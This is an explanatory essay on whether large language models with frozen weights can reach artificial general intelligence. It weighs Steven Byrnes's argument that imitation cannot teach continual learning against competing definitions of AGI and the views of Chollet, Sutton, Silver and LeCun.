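# Can large language models reach artificial general intelligence? The argument that they can solve only a fixed set of problems

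## What a language model learns, and what would count as general intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve set problems. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across intellectual work, though authors differ on exactly what it must be able to do. Much of the disagreement about whether LLMs can reach AGI is about learning. A person who doesn't know linear algebra can learn it in some months of study, but a released model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change during use. Some researchers infer that an LLM can only ever solve a fixed set of problems, while people can keep learning to solve new ones. Others expect larger models, more training by trial and reward, longer working texts and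 regular retraining to overcome this limit, or doubt that an AI needs to learn the way people do.

### From pretraining to use

Few developers publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. The larger model has 32 billion weights. We can follow its training from start to finish with a small problem: how many tiles cover a floor of 17 rows with 24 tiles in each? The answer is 408.

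Training starts with pretraining. The developers feed the network text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it. Suppose a page contains the sentence "17 rows of 24 tiles comes to 408", and "408" is a single token. After "comes to", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "408" gets a low probability, the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly to make "408" more likely. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo took about 45 days and used 5.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, since the network learns to reproduce what people wrote and the procedure doesn't check whether 408 is correct.

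Two shorter stages apply the same procedure to different text. In midtraining, the Olmo team used 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, including some worked reasoning. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens rich in long documents, so that it could handle about 65,000 tokens at once. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the tile question, it might answer it or add three more questions of the same kind, like those on a school worksheet.

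Post-training changes the weights in three further ways to turn the base model into one that answers questions. Supervised fine-tuning is more imitation, this time of good answers, such as "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408 tiles." Preference tuning shows the model pairs of answers and moves the weights towards the better of each pair. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at the tile problem, a program compares each final answer with 408, and the update makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The model has no text to copy, and a route to 408 that appears in no training document earns the same reward as a familiar one, so how much RLVR adds to imitation matters a great deal to both sides. Post-training took about nine days, and the whole run about 56, on a cluster of 1,024 processors, after which the weights no longer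 change.

In use, the model reads whatever is in its context window, including the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and the model's own output so far. It then performs a forward pass, in which the text goes through a stack of layers. Each layer reworks the output of the layer below, and the top layer gives probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so an early layer can use what a later one worked out only in a subsequent pass, through the tokens already written. This is why it helps a model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer. If the question is 17 × 24 and the model has written "17 × 20 is 340", every later pass can start from 340, and no single pass has to get from the question to 408. A long answer can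 take thousands of passes, none of which changes the model's weights.

Suppose the user adds that the supplier sells tiles only in tens, so orders must always round up. The model answers 410 and can keep rounding up for the rest of the conversation because the rule is in its context window. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a new conversation the next day, the model answers 408 again. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, AI researcher Andrew Lampinen defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Without it, he notes, a user who explains a topic to a model in one conversation has to explain it again in the next, unless the model keeps notes. Lampinen attributes the sharp division between learning in context and learning in the weights to how developers build these systems. Brains also have several learning mechanisms,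 but these work over overlapping time spans, and changes at synapses alone can last from milliseconds to a lifetime.

### Three things called an LLM

What becomes of the tile rule depends on what one means by "an LLM", and people mean at least three things.

In its narrowest sense, "large language model" means a single frozen model, in effect one file of weights. Such a model can learn a rule within its context, but it loses the rule when the conversation ends. It does not otherwise learn after training, but this only describes how it works. Even in this sense, the term covers both base models and post-trained ones, and an argument about the limits of imitation applies directly only to base models.

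Most people use a frozen model inside a larger system whose software runs code, searches documents and stores notes. The software can save the line "this customer's supplier sells in tens" and paste it into the next day's conversation. The model then answers 410, although its weights have not changed. Lampinen distinguishes notes that the model writes for itself from retrieval, in which the software fetches existing documents relevant to the task. Both are limited by how much text the context window can hold.

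The widest meaning is a developer's line of models, retrained every few months. If next year's training text includes the supplier's terms, next year's model may have the rule in its weights. The gains along such a line can be large, as with Olmo. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Ettinger and colleagues report 4.6% for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 and 80.6% for its successor, Olmo 3.1. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement in training, because Olmo 3.1 writes long chains of thought and the version of Olmo 2 tested was not a reasoning model. Neither model had to learn anything after its release for the line to improve. The learning took place in the training runs, where engineers chose the data, designed the rewards and decided when to stop.

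People misunderstand each other when one makes a claim about the frozen model and another answers with one of the wider meanings in mind. This happened in the comments under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. One commenter objected that a model can leave itself notes, for example about where to look first when a certain kind of bug recurs. Byrnes did disagree with this, because he thinks notes are of little use to a model whose weights contain no grasp of the subject. Another commenter suggested letting a model work something out in context, then training it on the result. Byrnes replied that such a system might or might not be possible, but that the learning would come from the code that collects data and reruns training, while his thesis was about what a model can learn by imitation. The retraining suggestion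 mostly did not contradict his thesis, because it concerned a wider system.

### Four bars for AGI

The meaning of "AGI" shifts in the same way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the knowledge it started with, the experience it has had and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they want.

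In Chollet's example of a network that plays a game, the "intelligent system" is the procedure that generates and trains the network. The finished network is a "skill program", a fixed record of what the procedure achieved. Applied to Olmo, this view would credit the training process with the answer 408 and count the trillions of tokens of text it used against its efficiency. But one could also treat the finished model and its context window together as the learner, count pretraining as prior knowledge, and ask how few examples the model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. Chollet's framework partly allows this, since a skill program may have a working memory and may adapt to new situations within its task. The same LLM could do poorly under one of these approaches and reasonably well under the other. Chollet doesn't set a threshold for general intelligence either. He treats generality as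 a matter of degree, and human-like AI would be a system that covers the human range of tasks and generalizes across it as well as people do.

Two later papers identify limits of an efficiency standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may be too restrictive in practice, because the puzzles he designed to test it could end up measuring an aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Standards based on performance carry the opposite risk, that existing systems meet them trivially. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a related physical measure, the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates in gaining it. A deployed model that has stopped learning scores zero, which the paper interprets as "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence". Frozen weights therefore imply that a model has no capacity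 to gain more intelligence, but not that it has none.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure is modeled on human psychometric tests and covers ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning on novel problems, working memory and vision, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information.

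The storage tests are easy by human standards. A tester introduces some fictional people, tells a 3,000-word story or teaches a made-up cipher, and asks about it after 48 hours' worth of other experience. User preferences, which would include the tile rule, must last a week. The tester asks the questions in a new session with external tools switched off, so the model can't rely on its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues class very long contexts and document retrieval as "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a missing ability. Their zeros therefore depend partly on what they count as part of the system. Lampinen observes that most chat products now keep notes about their users, and a grader who counted those notes as part of the product could reach a different score. The tests also mostly check whether information lasts. A system could remember every story and cipher and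 still be unable to learn a new branch of mathematics, which is the kind of learning that critics of LLMs mainly have in mind.

A model with no lasting memory can score at most 90% on this scale, so it can come close to AGI but never reach it. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to this and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the full profile beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same scores with averages that penalize gaps. GPT-5's working memory results have an ordinary average of 43.8 out of 100 but a geometric mean of 1.9, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. The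 choice of average makes no difference for long-term storage, where every component score is zero.

Byrnes judges a system by what it can get done. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that AGI does not yet exist because AI cannot write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention at any point. Hardly any individual could do this, but Byrnes also counts groups of people, and they do it without outside help. The test doesn't mention learning, but a job this long requires it, because a new company has to find out things about its products and customers that no training text could have contained. The AI could use notes and tools. It is less clear whether retrained models could take over along the way, since engineers who swapped in a better model would, on a strict reading, be intervening. Byrnes illustrates the missing ability with a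 person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, who improves rapidly within a few hours even though nobody has run a research project to prepare them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets its standard by occupation. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong record, put it at 2047. A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating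 top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is slightly unclear what the dates refer to.

This definition does not depend on how the system acquires its skills. A model that had every skill it needed at release would meet it without learning anything afterwards. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise as people learn. The cost limit covers running the system but not training it, so a developer could spend any amount on retraining between releases. A series of frozen models, each able to do more than the last, could in principle meet the definition even if none of them learned anything lasting after release.

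## The argument that a language model can solve only a fixed set of problems

The solvable set of a system is the set of problems it solves with at least a stated probability, within stated limits on time and tokens. A frozen model's solvable set stays the same from release to retirement. A person, by contrast, can usually solve many problems at forty that they couldn't solve at fifteen. Some critics of LLMs think this difference keeps any frozen model from being generally intelligent.

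Several writers come close to arguing that LLMs can solve only a "fixed set of problems", though nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in those terms. In February 2024, Chollet wrote that it takes no intelligence to be useful across "a set of known, fixed scenarios" (quoted in Willison 2024). In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis pictures the competence of LLMs as scattered points in the space of problems, plus the immediate neighbourhood of each point. He equates these points with "the set of problems the solutions to which are present in their training data". He grants that models generalize a little beyond this, but thinks people overestimate how much because they have a poor idea of what the training data contain. Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argues that looking up facts in a database does not enlarge "the set of things that are understood", whereas people have been enlarging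 it for thousands of years.

The five premises below are a reconstruction from these and related writings.

1. A released model has frozen weights and a bounded context window, which together fix its solvable set.
2. Human competence comes from a learning process that keeps enlarging a person's solvable set.
3. Text records the products of this process, such as proofs, programs and explanations, but not the process.
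4. Training a model to imitate the products does not give it the process.
5. Open-ended work, such as building up a company or a new science, needs the process.

If all five hold, an LLM cannot do open-ended work, and it falls short of any definition of AGI that includes such work.

Few people dispute that the weights are frozen. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that even memory features don't change them.

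The third premise is too strong. Drafts, worked solutions and forum arguments show people working things out, and developers can pay for more text of this kind. Still, a finished page usually leaves out most of the thinking behind it, and the training objective gives no special weight to the thinking that remains. *Process vs. Product* objects that word-for-word prediction uses massive amounts of computing to teach a model to match millions of different writing styles.

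### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes declined to argue publicly for his view that LLMs will fall short, partly because correct ideas about what they lack could help someone build what is missing. His March 2026 post on imitation learning makes part of that argument. He calls the point narrow and warns readers not to infer that LLMs are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He does believe they will never scale that far, as he says in *Foom & Doom 1*, but he does not intend the post to prove it.

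Byrnes starts from three examples of what he calls "real" continual learning: the deep Q network of 2013, which learned to play Atari video games; AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself; and the human brain. Each chooses its next action and permanently changes its own weights (or, in the brain, their equivalent), so it becomes more competent the longer it runs. Such systems can start from random weights and reach expert level, building on what they learned earlier. They also work out things that nobody has shown them. The Atari network improves with no expert to copy, and people invented language, mathematics and science without outside training data.

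Byrnes thinks that discussion of LLMs has reduced continual learning to keeping track of information, when the harder part is building new knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) also observes that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Against this view, Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that make a 15-year-old a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

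In the comments, Byrnes imagined giving a man from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man finds a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. A reader objected that LLMs, unlike this man, already have a broad base of understanding. Byrnes agreed that they have a decent understanding of whatever people have written down, but said the comparison applies to fields that nobody has invented yet.

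His main thought experiment uses the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A deep Q network estimates the future score, Q(s, a), that will follow from making move a when the screen shows s. After a move, the training procedure compares this estimate with

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next screen, the maximum is over the moves a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The network begins by playing more or less at random and gets better and better over a million iterations.

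Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, on this whole run to predict the Q network's next move, just as they would train an LLM to predict the next token. They then freeze its weights and have it play the most likely move each time. The transformer could plausibly copy how the Q network played at some stage of the run, but Byrnes doubts that it could keep improving as the Q network does. The Q network improves through changes to its weights over millions of steps. Because the transformer's weights are fixed, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes its input. Byrnes says the argument would still hold if the transformer used 10,000 forward passes with a chain of thought.

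He makes the same point about a typical person called Joe. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory (a branch of mathematics). But it cannot imitate how Joe learns during that month, or at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data.

The Breakout case shows that Byrnes's argument depends on the fourth premise and doesn't need the one about text. The imitator in that case sees every move the learner makes, and Byrnes still expects it to fail. If he is right, a complete archive of drafts and laboratory notebooks would not teach an LLM to learn either. He accepts this, and says that even the notes of the mathematicians who invented matrices would not help a model with no linear algebra in its weights.

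Byrnes argues that training could not, in practice, find the Q network's learning rule and build it into the transformer. He compares the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable algorithm. Given the record of the Breakout run, Solomonoff induction would converge on the actual Q network, including its rule for updating weights, but no real computer could carry it out. Transformer training searches only the functions that a transformer's forward pass can compute, and settles on the closest match. Searching over learning algorithms themselves would take an enormous amount of computation, because testing each candidate means running it at length. Byrnes estimates that even ambitious searches of this kind have covered a space of about 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no choices, far less than the code of a learning algorithm contains. He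 concludes that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it, and a developer who does that is no longer doing imitation learning.

Byrnes argues from plausibility and has not proved that fixed weights can't hold a general rule for learning. He accepts that learning in context can imitate a small number of weight updates. One reader saw no reason in principle why a system could not learn by imitation to run a learning algorithm, particularly if it could update its weights during use. Byrnes agreed in principle with a version of this in which designers have already written down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, and imitation could find the one that matches a given teacher. So his claim of impossibility covers ordinary transformers with frozen weights, but not every system that trains by imitation.

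The same reader had long argued that in-context learning alone would not be enough. He reported that relying on this view had, on the whole, made his predictions worse, and that he now leaned towards thinking occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning would be enough for continual learning. This is only one person's report, though it goes against his earlier position.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that imitation and real learning are so separate. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, he restates a similar argument by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to this argument, an LLM depends on human concepts because it models what a person would say next, and one trained on data from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. Patel replies that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it. For example, a model that has learned by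 imitation to write sensible attempts at a problem gives reinforcement learning something to reward. This reply weakens any argument that treats an LLM as a pure imitator, but Byrnes's reasoning about frozen weights does not depend on that assumption.

### A sealed country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has suggested that longer context windows might be enough to give it continual learning. Byrnes imagines sealing an actual country of geniuses off from the world, in a virtual reality, for the equivalent of 100 years. He says that whoever opened it would find new fields of science, new schools of philosophy and new ways of thinking about everything.

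To do the same, LLMs with very long contexts and no weight updates would have to build on fields that existed only in their contexts, because their weights would contain nothing about those fields. Byrnes therefore imagines a simpler test, which is to put a giant textbook of a science wildly different from anything in the training data into a model's context and ask the model to understand, criticize and extend that science. He thinks the model would "absolutely not" be able to, and infers that the sealed LLMs would fail too.

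The result depends on how long the datacenter stays sealed. Byrnes accepts that future LLMs might match what human geniuses would do in a minute, since a minute leaves little time to learn. His inference from the textbook to the century is reasonable, because a model that cannot use a new field after reading a textbook on it is unlikely to develop one itself. But his claim that a model could not use the textbook is a prediction, and the post reports no experiment to support it.

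### The claims Byrnes separates

A reader asked whether the post was about only base models or also models trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several beliefs, and listed them separately.

1. LLMs get most of their power from imitation learning.
2. A model cannot learn by imitation how to learn continually.
3. A model cannot acquire continual learning through any other kind of training either, including RLVR.
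4. A model cannot fluently use a large body of interrelated new concepts from its context. Nearly all of them must be in its weights, because the training data used them properly many times.
5. A closed system of LLMs cannot invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights.

He did not argue in the post that LLMs run mostly on imitation, and he holds that claim less firmly than the rest. The post mainly supports the three claims that follow it. He says his reasoning about Breakout leads to the one that includes RLVR. In that reasoning, frozen weights have to reproduce the effect of changing ones, which is equally difficult whether the weights came from imitation or from reward. Evidence that RLVR adds a great deal to a model would therefore weaken his view of where the power of LLMs comes from, but leave his view of continual learning mostly intact.

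The claim about new concepts in context is the easiest to test, since it predicts that models will fail at a task researchers can set up. The claim about a closed system rests on Byrnes's expectation that repeatedly training models on their own output won't work, though he says models trained this way would count as real continual learners by his standard. A reader pointed to a newly published system whose success in mathematics suggested that such training might work. Byrnes answered that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, while mathematicians made progress for a long time without one. He then left the argument, saying that time would tell.

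### One brain for every trade

Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* supplies much of the support for the premises about human competence and open-ended work. It describes three expectations about what happens when someone wants to use AI for something new, such as part of an industrial design process. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect engineers to do a lot of development work first. People who expect LLMs to become AGI think other AIs will eventually do this work. Byrnes expects that a real AGI would make the work unnecessary. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design can just learn it. The same design, without modification, invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. He takes this as evidence that a different kind of AI remains to be discovered.

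According to *Large language models are general but not that general*, published by DeepLearning.AI, when a leading laboratory wants an LLM to handle a particular programming language or a niche in finance, its researchers may find or generate large amounts of data on that subject, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that firms outside software have been slow to get value from AI because the models lack capabilities, and that blaming the usual delay in adopting a technology is an excuse. He quotes Byrnes's comparison with skilled, experienced immigrants, who fit into an economy straight away.

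Byrnes somewhat exaggerates a real difference between brains and models. Nobody redesigns a brain to produce an industrial designer, but teachers do, in a sense, engineer the learner's experience by writing courses, setting exercises and correcting mistakes for years. And a released LLM can already do useful work in many occupations without separate preparation for each. The comparison is strongest where there are no teachers, since the first industrial designer had to learn the trade without a course.

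Even if open-ended work requires learning, AI might not need much of it to have enormous effects. A reader of the March 2026 post argued that existing statistics, computer science and machine learning can still produce many easy gains in AI research, so models might automate that research without forming deep new concepts. If so, a system could have very large effects and still fail the test of the sealed datacenter, and it would not be AGI by a standard that includes founding new sciences.

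The researcher who posts as TsviBT argues that LLMs are limited because they have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding", which come mostly from the data. This claim is more careful than saying that LLMs can solve only a fixed set of problems listed in the training data, because old concepts can be combined to solve new problems. A model might use only methods it has seen to prove a theorem that nobody has proved before, so an original proof would count more against Ruthenis's description than against TsviBT's. TsviBT reports that some people think combining existing concepts is already enough to start rapid self-improvement, while others doubt that "concept" is a useful notion and prefer to look at rising benchmark scores.

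One of TsviBT's readers suggested that a modest change, such as a clever way of training continuously, might let AI do what people do, less efficiently but with a feasible amount of brute force. On this view, developers could meet LLMs' need for large amounts of data by using more text and computing. TsviBT replied that he sees this need more as a reason to doubt that models have the algorithms that would let them both learn from few examples and come up with new ideas. If he is right, more text and computing may still not produce new ideas. His inference seems fair but not compelling, because one missing ability could explain both shortcomings, but they could also have separate causes.

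### Why fixity alone proves nothing

In a strict sense, frozen weights fix what a model can solve. If its vocabulary has V tokens and its context window holds C of them, there are at most V^C different full windows, and for each one the weights determine the probability of every possible next token. The weights therefore also fix in advance the chance of a correct answer for a given problem, starting text and budget.

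But something similar is true of a newborn child. If the child's brain follows a fixed learning rule, its senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs each second, and its life is finite, then the child could have only finitely many sequences of experiences. The learning rule determines which problems the child could solve after each sequence, so the set of problems the child could ever solve is fixed at birth. Nobody would conclude from this that the child lacks general intelligence, so the first premise by itself gives the argument little support.

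The critics' argument depends on how the set of solvable problems changes over time. For many people, the set of problems they can solve in a day grows over decades of study, even allowing for what they forget. For a frozen model that begins a fresh conversation each day, the set stays the same. If the model continues one long conversation or keeps notes, its set may grow for a while. The critics claim that this growth soon stops, while the person's continues.

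Frozen weights do not by themselves limit a language model to a fixed set of problems. A computer's processor is also fixed, yet it can run any program if it has enough memory. Byrnes concedes that an LLM could do anything in a trivial sense, because it could carry out the steps of another program without understanding what the program does. He dismisses this as unrealistic, and he is probably right when time and text are limited to practical amounts. But the argument then depends on what models can do within those limits, which has to be tested by experiment.

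A toy example with invented numbers shows the difference. A field consists of 30 concepts, and understanding each one requires understanding the one before it. A learner adds one concept a week and keeps it. A frozen system takes in new concepts from its context almost at once, but it can hold only five that are not in its weights. It cannot drop the first to make room for the sixth, because the sixth depends on all the others. The last column of the table shows the results if developers retrain the system every four weeks and each retraining moves the concepts it holds into its weights.

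| End of week | Learner | Frozen system | System retrained every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 |

On a test at the end of the first week, the frozen system leads the learner by five concepts to one. On a test after 30 weeks, the learner leads by 30 to five. An exam on only the first five concepts would never show that the frozen system had stopped. It stops because it has room for only five new concepts. With room for 30, it would finish the field in the first week, with its weights still frozen. We can't infer whether real models have a limit of this kind, or how high it is, from the fact that their weights don't change.

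The retrained system finishes ten weeks before the learner, but only because someone gives it explanations of the later concepts. That is realistic for a field with textbooks. In the sealed datacenter, nobody has written those explanations, so the system would have to invent the concepts as well as absorb them.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee a growing set of solvable problems either. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents that kept updating their weights through a sequence of Atari games lost the ability to learn good ways of playing. Fewer units in their networks stayed active, which helped weaken the signals that drive learning. Researchers have also found that a network learning Breakout, the game in Byrnes's thought experiment, can interfere with its own earlier progress at that game. In the toy field, a learner who lost one concept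 for every new one would never advance. The second premise requires a way of learning that keeps working for decades, as people's does, and some systems with changing weights lack one too.

### Byrnes's correction about "plateau"

The argument about frozen weights applies to one model at a time, but developers keep releasing new ones. In 2023 Byrnes called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who expects LLM capabilities to level off before they reach "transformative AI", which would radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying he basically stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau".

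He explained the mistake with chess engines. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. The engines show no sign of levelling off, but they are not going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, they would level off at 50%, which could still be called a plateau. He wrote that he should have described a school of thought which holds that LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that those others are important enough to keep LLMs from transforming the world.

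The corrected view fits the past few years better than the prediction of a plateau does, because LLMs have kept improving. It is also harder to refute, because its defenders can assign every new success to the chess half of the test, whereas rising scores count against a plateau. To make the view testable, they have to say in advance what belongs in the other half. Byrnes has named some tasks that do, including mastering a new science from a textbook in the model's context and his test of building up a company unaided.

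## Other accounts of what language models lack

Byrnes thinks AGI needs a learning algorithm that a language model cannot acquire by imitation. Other sceptics describe the gap differently and disagree about how to close it. François Chollet, Richard Sutton, David Silver, Yann LeCun and Herbert Roitblat want systems that work on different principles from an LLM trained on text. Dwarkesh Patel thinks LLMs mainly need a way to keep learning once they are in use. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved that no method of learning from human data can work in practice.

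### Chollet: stored programs and new ones

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, thinks of an LLM as a store of small programs. Training on text fills the store, and a prompt makes the model retrieve the closest match and run it. If the store holds one program that mirrors a picture and another that recolours it, the model can solve a puzzle that needs only mirroring. To mirror just the shapes that touch the border and then recolour any that overlap, the model has to build a new program from old parts. More text would add programs, but Chollet doesn't think it would add the ability to combine them. He compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

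In an August 2024 keynote, summarized in the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that much of the apparent progress in LLMs' weak areas came from human annotators patching failures one at a time. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles he had designed to test how systems handle unfamiliar tasks. The announcement, which Willison quotes, credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, each acting as a new program written in words for the puzzle at hand. He still held that a model that only retrieves stored programs cannot adapt to novelty, but he now thought that a system containing an LLM could.

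He also thought o3 was limited because it wrote its programs in words. A computer can run a program written in code and check the result, but another model has to judge a program written in words, and it may judge wrongly. He thought o3 had learned to write and judge these programs from human examples, whereas AlphaZero learned board games on its own. In August 2025 he told Patel that he expected AGI in about five years, down from his earlier estimate of about ten. He favours combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that fits a few examples and a neural network suggests which candidates to try first. Reasoning models have moved some way towards this.

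Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The later versions of ARC-AGI are attempts to find such tasks. The second tests whether a system can combine concepts it has learned. The third, covered at its launch in 2026 by Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, puts AI agents into simple games that they have to work out for themselves. Models have since made rapid progress on the third version too. Chollet's standard is clear, but it depends on how inventive the test designers are, and their failure to find such tasks for a year or two would be only weak evidence that AGI had arrived.

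*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, quantifies the difference in efficiency. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The post puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000.

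The ratio comes from an unequal comparison, because the network started with almost no knowledge of the world and the person already understood maps, armies and deception. It is also weak evidence about LLMs, which bring what they learned in pretraining to any new task. The post also claims that no LLM had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That is now out of date, because models have contributed new results in mathematics.

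### Sutton and Silver: learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, argue that systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science. They say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the good sources, and that these don't contain theorems and technologies nobody has discovered yet. A model trained to reason like people also inherits their mistakes. As in Sutton's example of relativity, a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits. To replace such explanations, people had to make predictions, act on them and see what happened.

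Silver and Sutton propose agents that differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent would live in one long stream of experience, which might last years, whereas a chatbot has short, separate conversations. It would act on the world and observe it directly, through sensors and software as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured results, and it would plan using its own predictions of what its actions will cause. A health agent, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice worked for that person. In the usual kind of training, a human rater judges whether a cake recipe looks good. Silver and Sutton would count it as real feedback if somebody baked the cake and reported how it tasted.

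In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton went further, arguing that an LLM has no real goal, because predicting the next token does not change the world, and that it cannot be surprised in the way a learner can. If a user responds unexpectedly, the model does not change. More text would not help, since text records what other people did and what happened to them, and contains few records of the model's own failed attempts.

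This proposal differs less from current LLMs than Sutton suggests. One of the main examples in the 2025 paper is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that used a pretrained language model. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more, using a proof checker to test its attempts. RLVR also rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, although these are usually short and confined to checkable tasks. So a developer could accept most of what Silver and Sutton want and still begin with an LLM. Their view would be weaker if a model that learned only from human records went well beyond what people knew, or if practice on checkable tasks also made models better at work whose results take months to appear.

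*Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), takes a similar view of passive learning in a chapter chaired by the roboticist Alan Mackworth. It argues that an agent that only watches the world through text or video cannot learn how to act in it. Such an agent typically learns which things go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. The chapter adds that a body is enough to give an agent this ability but not strictly necessary, which leaves open the possibility that an agent could gain it by running experiments in software.

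### LeCun: predicting in a model of the world

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta around the end of 2025 to found his own company, thinks that AI must learn how the world behaves and plan by predicting the results of possible actions. He doubts that text can teach this. In talks he has compared an LLM's training text, which is roughly 10^14 bytes and includes nearly all the public text on the internet, with what a four-year-old has seen. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second, the child has also received about 10^14 bytes of raw visual data. Much of what the child learns from it, such as how a cup tips over, is too obvious for anyone to write down.

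However, the number of bytes someone receives is a poor measure of what they learn. People born blind do not receive this visual data and are just as intelligent as anyone else. They do handle objects and move around, which fits Sutton's emphasis on action better than LeCun's figures about sight.

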